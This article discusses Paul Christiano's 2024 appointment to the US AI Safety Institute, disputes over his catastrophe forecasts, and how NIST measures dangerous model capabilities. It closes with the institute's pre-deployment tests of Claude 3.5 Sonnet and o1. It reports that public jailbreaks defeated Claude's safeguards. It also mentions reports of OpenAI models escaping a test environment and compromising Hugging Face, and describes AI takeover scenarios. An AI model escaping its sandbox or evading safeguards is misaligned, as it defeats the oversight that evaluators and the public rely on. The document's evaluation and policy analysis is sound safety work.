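Commerce went ahead with the appointment and gave the news first to Axios. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) includes supportive statements from officials and outsiders but does not mention the reported unrest. Locascio said that each new leader brought "unique experiences" that would help the institute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that hiring Christiano showed Commerce was serious about dealing with AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". Cuéllar, who was not speaking for the government, may have been responding to the doubts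 about objectivity, though he did not mention them.

The closest thing to an official answer came at the House hearing in May. FedScoop reported that Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was worried about "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute and about whether it would concentrate on existential threats at the expense of harms people were already suffering. Locascio replied that it would focus on "safety science" and test large language models to make sure they were safe to use. She promised that everything it did would be "science based".

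This addressed the worry about method and, to some extent, the one about ideology, but Locascio did not explain how the institute would divide its effort between present harms and possible catastrophes. FedScoop's account of the hearing includes no questions about resignations or about how NIST had recruited Christiano. It does say that the workforce had "so far been protected", but that referred to budget cuts and could be true even if a few scientists had resigned in protest.

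## The April 2024 appointment and the dispute over his forecasts

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced Christiano's appointment on 16 April 2024, along with four others. The department said he would design and run tests of frontier models, looking mainly for "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute to guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks from these models. The job gave him no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

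Some critics mistakenly thought Christiano ran the whole institute. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, present a podcast that mocks AI hype. In their episode *A Flood of AI Hell* (2024), Bender read out an Ars Technica headline about the government appointing an "AI doomer" to "run AI safety" at the institute. The headline was roughly right about his job, but moments later she described him as "running the U.S. AI Safety Institute". NIST had introduced Kelly as the institute's director in February, and she still held that post. Christiano's title, head of AI safety, made the mistake easy to make.

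### The other four appointees

Of the five people Commerce named that day, only Christiano had a biography that mentioned working at an AI company or testing frontier models. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was a social anthropologist who had spent more than ten years managing research programmes for the US military and intelligence agencies, including work on how to measure trust. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, was a lawyer who had managed internal operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency.

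Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was a political scientist on leave from Stanford who had written books on technology and ethics. He would lead the institute's dealings with civil society groups. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, specialised in the social impact of new technology and had advised the UN's human rights office. He had also worked on the AI Risk Management Framework at NIST, and then on Biden's order at the White House.

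Latonero's appointment weakens the argument that outsiders were taking over NIST, because he had helped with the document that best represented the agency's usual method. He and Reich also knew much about the harms that critics feared the institute would neglect. But Commerce did not ask either of them to design tests, so their backgrounds balanced Christiano's in the leadership team as a whole but much less in the testing itself. Tabassi, who led the technical programmes, was the person most likely to balance him there.

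Raimondo said the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer". Locascio said the new leaders would "help establish the measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, stressed the mix of people from civil society, technology and science. None of them mentioned Christiano's forecasts, which were in the headlines by the next day.

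### Where the 50% came from

SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) opened by reporting that one of the five had once predicted a 50% chance of AI development ending in doom. Ars Technica put it more strongly in its subheading, which Bender read out as saying that Christiano had predicted "a 50 percent chance of AI killing all of us".

Christiano had not predicted that. The figure comes from *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, a 22 April 2023 episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. About two minutes of the nearly two-hour conversation covered the likelihood of "death by AI".

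Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) has the fullest account of the exchange. The hosts asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was, referring to a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than 20 years. He answered that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans died.

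He then explained that he disagreed with Yudkowsky about speed. Yudkowsky expected the world to change extremely fast once somebody had built advanced AI, while Christiano imagined something more like a year between AI that was "a pretty big deal" and the faster changes that would follow. On that view, he said, many things "may feel like AI problems because they happen very shortly after you build AI". After this explanation, he said that "overall" there might be more like "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level.

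The 10–20% was therefore his estimate for one kind of disaster, and the 50% seems to have covered every disaster that might follow soon after human-level AI. The 50% was also conditional on such AI existing, and he was not predicting when that would happen. Christiano is partly responsible for the confusion, since he used "doom" broadly just after the hosts had used it narrowly.

The two figures were soon quoted separately. *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, by the podcast's co-host, Hoffman, gave only the 10–20%. On 25 April a user of X posted the 50% and kept the condition about human-level AI. Three news outlets covered the remarks on 3 May. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), used the lower figure, while Business Insider and The Independent used the higher one. The Independent's article,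 *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023), also said that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI destroying humanity.

By March 2024, press coverage was starting to drop the condition Christiano had attached to his 50% forecast. The Daily Beast reproduced the X post but wrote that he had predicted a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity". A month later, SiliconANGLE quoted both of his figures but put the 50% first, as if that had been his direct answer to the hosts' question.

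### His separate estimates

In 2023, Christiano wrote a short post, "My views on 'doom'", largely because he had seen people misinterpret the numbers from the podcast. It gives separate estimates for three outcomes, which a reader charted in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*.

| Outcome | Estimate | How he divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15%: AI that humans build takes over. 7%: that AI does not take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later |
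| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover. 9%: the deaths from other causes. 15%: other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

By "powerful" he meant AI that could make human labour obsolete. The three totals cannot be added because the outcomes overlap. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, which in turn includes most or all of the 11% for deaths in a takeover.

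The podcast's "50/50" is much closer to the 46% than to either of the other totals, so it was probably a rough version of the same estimate. The 46% includes a 20% chance that most people die within ten years. The other 26 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive after ten years, but AI has taken over (11%) or humanity has ruined its prospects in some other way (15%). So even if humanity irreversibly damaged its future, Christiano thought it somewhat more likely than not that most people would survive the first decade.

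Christiano told a reader that by "most people" he meant more than half of humanity, not everyone. He gave no separate figure for extinction, but his estimate for those ten years could not have been higher than the 20% he gave for most people dying, since extinction would include that outcome. "A 50 percent chance of AI killing all of us" was therefore at least two and a half times too high. The 20% also includes deaths in wars and terrorist attacks that AI might only have helped to bring about.

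The estimates also took into account that people would try to prevent these disasters. In the discussion under the post, Christiano guessed that without any effort to avoid a takeover, the chance that AI built by humans would take over would be about 50% instead of 15%. He warned that "no effort" was hard to define, but if he was roughly right, precautions would remove about two-thirds of that risk. That belief is a good reason to take a job testing models, and it doesn't fit well with the fatalism that the word "doomer" suggests.

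Christiano called these numbers best guesses, and none of them came from a model or a data set. He said he might give 33% one day and 66% another, and told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that only the 15% was closely related to his work, and he didn't recommend relying even on that. He advised more strongly against relying on the others, including the 46%. That category was also debatable. A reader of the charts pointed out that a dictatorship might last a thousand years and then end, in which case the future would be neither good nor irreversibly damaged.

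AI researchers often give probabilities like these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that a 10% "p(doom)", their shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, can express enormous uncertainty inside a lab, though almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Christiano's numbers should also be read as expressions of uncertainty. But a critic of the appointment could drop the 50% figure without weakening their case much, because a one-in-five chance of most people dying is still a startling thing for a government scientist to believe.

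### The "doomer" label

In 2023 Business Insider called Yudkowsky an "AI doomer" in an article that quoted Christiano disagreeing with him. Within a year journalists were using the term for Christiano. It fits him in that he took, and still takes, the possibility of catastrophe very seriously, but it fits less well if it means someone who expects catastrophe. He estimated that an irreversibly damaged future was slightly less likely than not, while one reader of his post put the same outcome at 80–90%. Christiano told another reader that he had little sympathy for people confident that AI takeover would be a real problem and hard to fix, and just as little for people confident of the opposite.

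The label let people with very different politics object to the same appointment. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), published a week after the announcement, accused the administration of turning a "previously neutral" agency against the AI industry. It called Christiano "a leader" of effective altruism who believed in a 50/50 chance of AI causing human extinction. The article gives no evidence that he was a leader of the movement, and it misstates his forecast.

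The Federalist's larger argument was that Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism, was paying for a network of groups that wanted strict government control of AI, and that Christiano was part of a "pipeline" from that network into government. It gave the example of a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, which would have let a new agency seize models and halt their development in an emergency. It is fair to ask who pays for policy work, but the article does not connect Christiano with the bill, and his new job gave him none of the powers in the bill.

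### Bender's criticism

Bender wanted more control of AI companies, unlike The Federalist, which wanted less. She argued that talk of AI doom had infected Biden's order and led to Christiano's appointment. She began her account with Reed's recollection that Biden had found more to worry about in AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, though she doubted the film would have mattered if people hadn't already been talking about AI doom. She thought the country needed rules for what companies were already doing, such as surveillance and flooding the internet with machine-made text, and had no need for an AI Safety Institute.

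She was largely right about the order's role, since NIST's duties under it gave the agency an obvious reason to want someone like Christiano. The film is much weaker evidence, because Reed's point was that Biden would have worried after seeing it even if he had not been worried before.

Bender (2024) made her fuller argument a month before the appointment in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, which attacked a government-commissioned report on extinction risk. She thought such warnings drew attention to the technology and away from the people who build, sell and use it. She said they pushed aside harms such as the exploitation of workers who clean up AI output, the taking of creative work, environmental damage and the use of automated decisions to avoid responsibility for people's care. She called the risks in these warnings "imaginary 'safety' risks". She argued that worrying about AI-assisted weapons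 meant assuming AI would be far more useful to an attacker than a web search or a library, and that worrying about loss of control took a bigger leap because it rested on a belief that the systems were about to become conscious.

The objection about consciousness is weak. Alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal very capably, which doesn't require consciousness. Christiano's own Pong-playing program did this on a tiny scale. The comparison with a library is better, and it can be tested by checking how far people get with and without a model. If Bender was right, competent tests of dangerous capabilities should have helped her case. She could still answer that the tests would take money and attention away from undisputed harms that needed them more. She has kept to the general argument since, telling the BBC in 2026 that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern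 of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Bender also objected to Commerce calling RLHF a safety technique, saying it was just a way of setting up machine learning. The disagreement is partly about wording, since RLHF can make a system safer without guaranteeing that it is safe.

### The worry about present harms

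Raimondo had received a more moderate version of the complaint on 18 March 2024, 11 days after VentureBeat reported the staff objections. Twenty-one groups signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Data & Society, another signatory, described the letter in *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) as a response to the attention that some people in industry and government were giving to speculative "existential" risks.

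The groups did not name Christiano, but they said they appreciated that NIST had "sought to quickly onboard experts" in new kinds of risk, which may have been a polite reference to the news about him. They accepted that such risks deserved some attention but worried that addressing them would lead NIST to do less about biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions on benefits, civil rights abuses in policing and other harms that people were already suffering. They pointed out that Biden's order had also given NIST work on these subjects, including support for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights, and asked for enough staff and money to do all of it.

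They also argued that the two kinds of work could support each other. Testing a system before release, assessing its effects and continuing to measure them afterwards are useful whether the danger is discrimination or an attack on a power grid. They wanted NIST to study the people around a system as well as the system itself. In cybersecurity, for example, staff habits can matter as much as software flaws.

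This seems the strongest criticism, because it doesn't depend on Christiano's beliefs or on anyone's forecast being wrong. The claim that the methods carry over is only partly convincing, though. An audit for racial bias and a test of whether a model can break into a computer network both need careful design, but they need different experts, and in 2024 NIST was short of money for either.

Christiano's defenders mostly pointed to his qualifications and to the order's demands, as Kaushik had in March. This did not address the worry about priorities, and the obvious answer to that was more money. On 23 April, a week after the announcement, more than 80 companies, universities and other organisations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's planned AI work in the next fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). They included a software industry association, the consumer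 advocates Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for its warnings about extinction. They were not defending Christiano, but their request shows that people who disagreed about which AI risks mattered most could still want NIST to do the work.

More money alone would not have settled how the institute divided its time. Reich's job was to make sure it heard from groups like those that had written to Raimondo. Commerce specifically assigned Christiano to test models for threats to national security, but it gave none of the other four a similar assignment for discrimination.

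## Whether tests for catastrophic risk fit NIST's science of measurement

Christiano's new job was to test for dangers that, in April 2024, had mostly not occurred. Kaushik's remark to VentureBeat about "hypothetical risks" had pointed to an objection that would apply to anyone in the post, whatever they thought of effective altruism. The objection is that NIST measures things that exist, such as a length, a dose of radiation or the error rate of a piece of software, and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. If NIST published numbers about one, its reputation would make guesses look more reliable than they are.

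### What makes a number a measurement

Mammography illustrates what metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, expect of a reading. A clinic's dose reading has *traceability* because a chain of calibrations connects it to NIST's radiation laboratory. No calibration is perfect, so each link adds some doubt. *Measurement uncertainty* is the size of the total doubt, usually given as a range that probably contains the true value. The reading has *reproducibility* if another inspector with another instrument gets nearly the same result.

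A test has *validity* if its score reflects what its users want to know. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, uses the example of testing a model's reasoning with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems may cover too little of what people mean by reasoning, which is a failure of content validity. The scores may also disagree with those from other accepted tests of reasoning, which is a failure of criterion validity. Predictive validity is the extent to which the scores predict how well the model will later do on work that matters.

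A mammography dose does well on the first three counts, but a patient mainly wants to know the chance that the radiation will cause cancer, and no instrument measures that. Scientists estimate it largely from people who received much larger doses, so their estimate is far less certain than the dose. NIST supplies only the dose. It has long measured present quantities that other people use to estimate future harm, so the contrast between real things and hypothetical harms is too simple. A fairer objection is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with test scores, whereas radiation scientists can relate doses to actual cancers.

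Capability tests also lack traceability in the strict sense, since no laboratory keeps a reference unit for hacking skill. But NIST's fingerprint tests and face-recognition study had no reference unit either. NIST wrote in a draft paper on measuring AI that it did not think a single meaningful measure of all AI was possible, and that it would develop evaluations where they were most needed.

### From a test task to a judgement of risk

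A capability evaluation starts with the choice of tasks. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a 2024 draft from the institute, recommends that developers base this choice on "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse a model, what they might do with it and which of its capabilities would help them. It says developers should then test those capabilities, or something close enough to allow reliable conclusions about them.

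Testing a model on the actual misuse is often illegal or too dangerous, so testers may use a substitute task. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) described how such a task might relate to the actual misuse and how much a tester could conclude from the results.

| Relation to the misuse | Example | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Fairly direct evidence of what an attacker could do |
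| Safe substitute | Helping someone make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Much the same, if the substitute takes the same skills |
| One step of the misuse | Novices using the model for a hard part of a laboratory procedure | Poor results suggest the model would fail at the whole |
| Similar skills | Ordinary use of the model in a biology laboratory | Rough evidence, for cases where a large error is acceptable |
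| Easier task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests the model is not a significant risk |

Easier tasks can help testers rule out danger with little effort, but only if the testers know which tasks are easy for a model. Later work at NIST gives some reason to doubt that they do. The agency's statisticians used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had chosen, according to NIST's *New Report*. These were exam questions, not steps in building a weapon, but the result suggests that a model could fail a test labeled easy and still be capable of the harder misuse.

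The next step is to draw out the model's best performance, which AI researchers call elicitation. The second draft of AI 800-1 told evaluators to adjust the prompts, add software tools and retrain the model if necessary, then to allow for anything a determined attacker could do that they had not done. This has no real counterpart in dosimetry, since an inspector's effort does not change how much radiation a source emits. It also makes the results lopsided, because one real success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may only show that the tester gave up too soon.

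Someone then has to score the results. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, and an attempted break-in either works or doesn't. Grading written instructions for a laboratory procedure takes an expert, or another AI model working from the expert's criteria, and NIST warned that automated grading can introduce further error. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) examines the common practice of shuffling the items and averaging the AI judge's scores. This worked for ranking items whose quality differed enough, but could give inconsistent conclusions about which of two groups was better. More careful averaging will not fix this, because the judge's scores do not rise linearly with quality.

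The last step is to infer the danger from the score. In the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST called the relationship between a measured capability and its potential for harm "often unclear". An attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way of spreading the result. They may already have tools that suit them better than a chatbot, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything they can learn from a model. One way to clarify the relationship is an uplift study, which examines how much a model helps people with a task, ideally by comparing them with others who do not have the model. Bender thought the warnings about AI weapons had neglected a similar comparison, with what people could find in a library.

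### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a tester gives a model 40 hacking tasks and it solves 18, or 45%. The standard error of that score is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 / 40}$, or about 7.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 30% to 60%. If testers repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random from a large pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate for the whole pool. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks.

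The interval assumes that the tester cares about the pool. In a February 2026 publication, NIST AI 800-3, the agency distinguished "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The same 18 out of 40 can give very different uncertainties for the two. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is

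$$\sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ is the number of times the model tries each one. $B$ is the variation between tasks in the model's chance of success, and $W$ is the variation when it repeats the same task. At an average of 45%, $B$ and $W$ add up to about 0.25.

If the model always solves the same 18 tasks and always fails the other 22, $W$ is zero. Running each task ten times leaves the interval for the pool at 30% to 60%, although the score on those 40 tasks is exactly 45%. If instead the model has a 45% chance on every task each time, $B$ is zero, and ten runs of each task narrow the interval to about 40% to 50%. Real models fall in between. NIST described two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. One set contained word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether an argument was logically valid. On the table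 problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another.

Treating a model's accuracy on a benchmark as its accuracy on the wider universe of questions can produce a false ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly by the first measure but not by the second. NIST recommended a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

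This arithmetic doesn't show whether the pool of tasks represents the danger. Testers use tasks that they can write, run safely and grade, and these are rarely a random sample of everything an attacker might try. If all 40 are puzzles like those in hacking competitions, the interval describes success at such puzzles, and a hospital's network could be much harder or much easier to attack. The model may also have seen the puzzles during training. Commenting on AI 800-1 in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues pointed out that a model might do well on a well-known test of weapons knowledge simply because it had memorised the questions.

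The interval also does not account for better elicitation. Suppose another tester rewrites the prompt and lets the model run code, and the model solves eight more tasks. The score is now 26 out of 40, or 65%, which is above the original interval. The first tester's calculation was correct, but it applied only to the model with one prompt and no tools.

Metrologists are used to errors that repeating a measurement does not reduce. Their standard method lets them estimate parts of an uncertainty from experience or a manufacturer's specifications, provided they explain how. So an estimate such as "we think better tools could add 10 to 20 points" is consistent with NIST's tradition, as long as the tester gives reasons for it and others can try to exceed it.

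A personal probability of catastrophe, such as those Christiano gave in 2023, is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody can repeat the century many times and count the catastrophes. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who put the chance at 10% and someone who put it at 50% can both say the outcome was consistent with their view. Forecasters can build a record on questions that are settled sooner, but success at predicting next year's test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting the end of civilisation. These probabilities can reasonably influence what a scientist studies first, but NIST would have been wrong to present them as measurements.

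### The institute's attempt to join the two traditions

In May 2024, a month after Christiano's appointment, the institute published a strategic vision. NIST said it was based on two principles, "that beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "that AI safety depends on science". The first is close to what an alignment researcher might say, and the second to what a metrologist might say. Both are hard to disagree with, but they don't specify how to do the science.

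The first draft of AI 800-1 was a more serious attempt. Its title page credits the institute and no individuals, so it does not show how much Christiano contributed. The draft lists seven problems with measuring misuse risk before giving any advice. It asks developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to explain how their test tasks relate to the capability they are worried about, which is in effect an argument that the tests are valid.

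The draft guidance covered only deliberate misuse by people, including current harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It did not cover AI takeover, the subject of Christiano's best-known forecasts. The draft should have reassured anyone who feared that he would turn his most speculative worries into NIST guidance.

Parts of NIST's guidance depended on numbers that nobody knew how to measure. NIST asked developers to estimate the scale, frequency or probability of attempts to misuse a model, to set a level of risk they considered unacceptable, and to release the model only if the risk was below that level. A company following this advice could present a comparison of two guesses as risk management.

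Commenters with different interests noticed the weakness. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, welcomed the opening list of measurement problems but thought the institute had largely forgotten it when it gave its advice. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) asked the institute to provide technical guidance for every practice and to label any practice without such guidance "aspirational". The association had a commercial reason to want softer advice, but it also had a good practical reason. Lawmakers in Colorado and elsewhere had begun to write NIST guidance into law, so a company could be legally required to do something that nobody yet knew how to do.

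Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, were much more sympathetic to the institute's purpose and wanted developers of the most capable models to do more. They too thought the science was in its infancy, and wrote that estimates of risk were still too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company should release a model. They preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which testers can evaluate more reliably. A company would release a model only if it lacked a dangerous capability or the company had adequate protections against misuse. This seems right to me as far as measurement goes, though somebody still has to judge which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter.

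In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a mechanism for reporting misuse after a model's release. AI testers lack the record of actual harm that radiation scientists can compare with earlier measurements, and such reports could eventually supply some of it.

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order behind it. The institute added the detailed account of test methods and appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. It put more weight on "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do. It also conceded in a footnote that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully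 "based on the state of the science", which partly met the trade group's request.

The best addition was advice to compare test results with what happened after developers released similar models, which directly checks whether the tests are valid. But NIST still expected developers to weigh an estimated risk against their own tolerance for it, so the objection from Schuett and colleagues largely still applied. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted that the guidance did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, a complaint about the institute's priorities that better statistics would not have resolved.

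### Guidance since 2025

In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its guidance turned to how to run tests. In January 2026 the center released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described practices to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", nearly two years after Kaushik had called the subject uncharted territory.

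Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed out that the draft drew on NIST's established guide to measurement uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted the center to also treat reliability as a goal of testing, alongside accuracy. They had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly. The same model could succeed at a task and then fail it under identical conditions, or fail because someone had reworded the request.

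A model that is too unreliable for a business may still be useful to an attacker. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An average score can therefore understate the danger when an attacker can easily try again after a failure. The average is less misleading for biology, where a failed experiment may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

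NIST has also returned to one of its oldest methods, withholding test data. In July 2026 it launched a programme to test models on data they had not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Testing on unseen data deals with memorisation better than any statistical correction could.

Other NIST work has tried to bring evaluation closer to real use. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot that combined different kinds of evidence in "measurement trees". Schwartz, the first-named author of the pilot's plan, later criticised tests that ignore how people use AI. In August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) proposed a four-stage method that organisations could use to design their own assessments of a system's real-world effects.

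Judging how dangerous a model is from its test scores has proved much harder to standardise. The international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States, now has "measurement" in its name and is known as NAAIMES. It completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover the interpretation of results, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, though NAAIMES said many of its practices applied to agents too.

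### How much of the objection survives

Testers can already observe some of what the institute was asked to measure, such as a model's ability to break into a computer. The claim that it was asked to measure things that do not exist was therefore never quite right, and events have weakened it further. By July 2026, PYMNTS had noted reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, including harm from misuse and from systems' unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Incidents like those reported fall far short of a catastrophe, but they give researchers something real to compare with test results.

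The complaint about immature methods was correct in 2024 and is still partly correct, but it applies to much of AI testing, not only to tests for extreme risks. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) told its testers that traditional comprehensive testing was no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can change those outputs. The same problems affect audits for discrimination. A NIST scientist who rejected capability tests on these grounds would also have had to reject much of the agency's other work on AI.

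The strongest objection is to turning a test score into a probability of catastrophe. The evidence for that step is strongest in cybersecurity, where testers can attack real systems, and weaker in biology, where they must use harmless substitutes and test single steps. No accepted test yields a probability of an AI takeover. NIST can properly report that a model solved 18 of 40 tasks, under stated conditions and with a stated uncertainty, and explain why those tasks matter, but it has no comparable basis for saying how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

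Uplift studies are the most direct way to narrow the gap because they measure what people can do with a model's help. On 24 November 2026 the center, by then renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a NIST draft on how to run these studies.

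## What he and the institute did, April 2024 to March 2026

The institute needed a developer's permission to test a model before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such testing on 29 August 2024, about four and a half months after Commerce announced Christiano's appointment. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

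*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement set no minimum testing time and mentioned no power to delay a release. Kelly called the agreements "just the start".

The arrangement gave the institute a reason to go easy on the companies, since either could stop sharing its models if it disliked the results. This threat to objectivity would have existed whoever held Christiano's job, and it had nothing to do with effective altruism. He did have a history with both companies, though, having done research at OpenAI and served on Anthropic's trust in early 2024.

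### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first published test under the agreements was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. The model is long obsolete, so its scores now matter mainly as a record of how the institute worked.

The two institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. The testers first ran practice tasks and read through the results for faults in their own set-up that might have held the model back. They fixed those faults before running the full tests.

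For hacking and software tasks, the model worked as an agent. A program sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model reasoned about what to do and proposed a command, which the program ran on an isolated virtual computer. The program then sent back the output, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

The American institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. The model solved 13, or 32.5%, and the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly so that the model was less likely to have seen them in training. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the tasks that experts rated as suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security. It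 solved five (36%) of the 14 tasks rated at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience. The previous Sonnet solved four (29%).

British testers also reran some tasks that the model had failed, giving it hints or correcting it when it went off course, to find out how little human help it needed. This was sensible because a real attacker would often work with the model.

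Only the American institute published its biology results. It asked the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, interpreting scientific figures and planning how to clone DNA. It roughly matched them at reading tables, and slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could run bioinformatics software for the sequence questions. The experts also had tools for those questions, so testing the model without any would have made the comparison unequal and understated what the model could do.

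AI development was the area closest to Christiano's forecasts, since one route to disaster he had described was AI building smarter AI. NIST gave a more everyday reason for testing it, that engineers could use a model to make existing software more capable. The American institute asked the model to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models. It averaged 57% on a scale from no improvement (0%) to the best humans had achieved (100%).

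The safeguard results were the least flattering to Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. The British institute also routinely defeated them. NIST softened the finding by adding that other companies' models had the same weakness. But it did publish the finding, which is some evidence that dependence on Anthropic's goodwill had not stopped the institute from reporting unfavorable results.

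The institutes warned readers not to treat their findings as a judgement of whether the model was safe to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities in a limited time, and users would probably find ways to get more out of the model. Each attempt had also cost far less than paying a person to do the task, so a bigger budget might have produced higher scores. The biology tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, and the institutes suggested uplift studies in real laboratories as a better guide to what the model could help people do.

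They also reported uncertainty, although the error bars in the technical report show only one standard error. For the American hacking score, that is about 7.4 percentage points either way, so the one-task gap between the upgraded Sonnet and the best comparison model was very weak evidence of a real difference.

### The test of OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the two institutes published their test results 13 days later. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with its hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The published work covered the same areas as before except safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

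The version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes when using software tools. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

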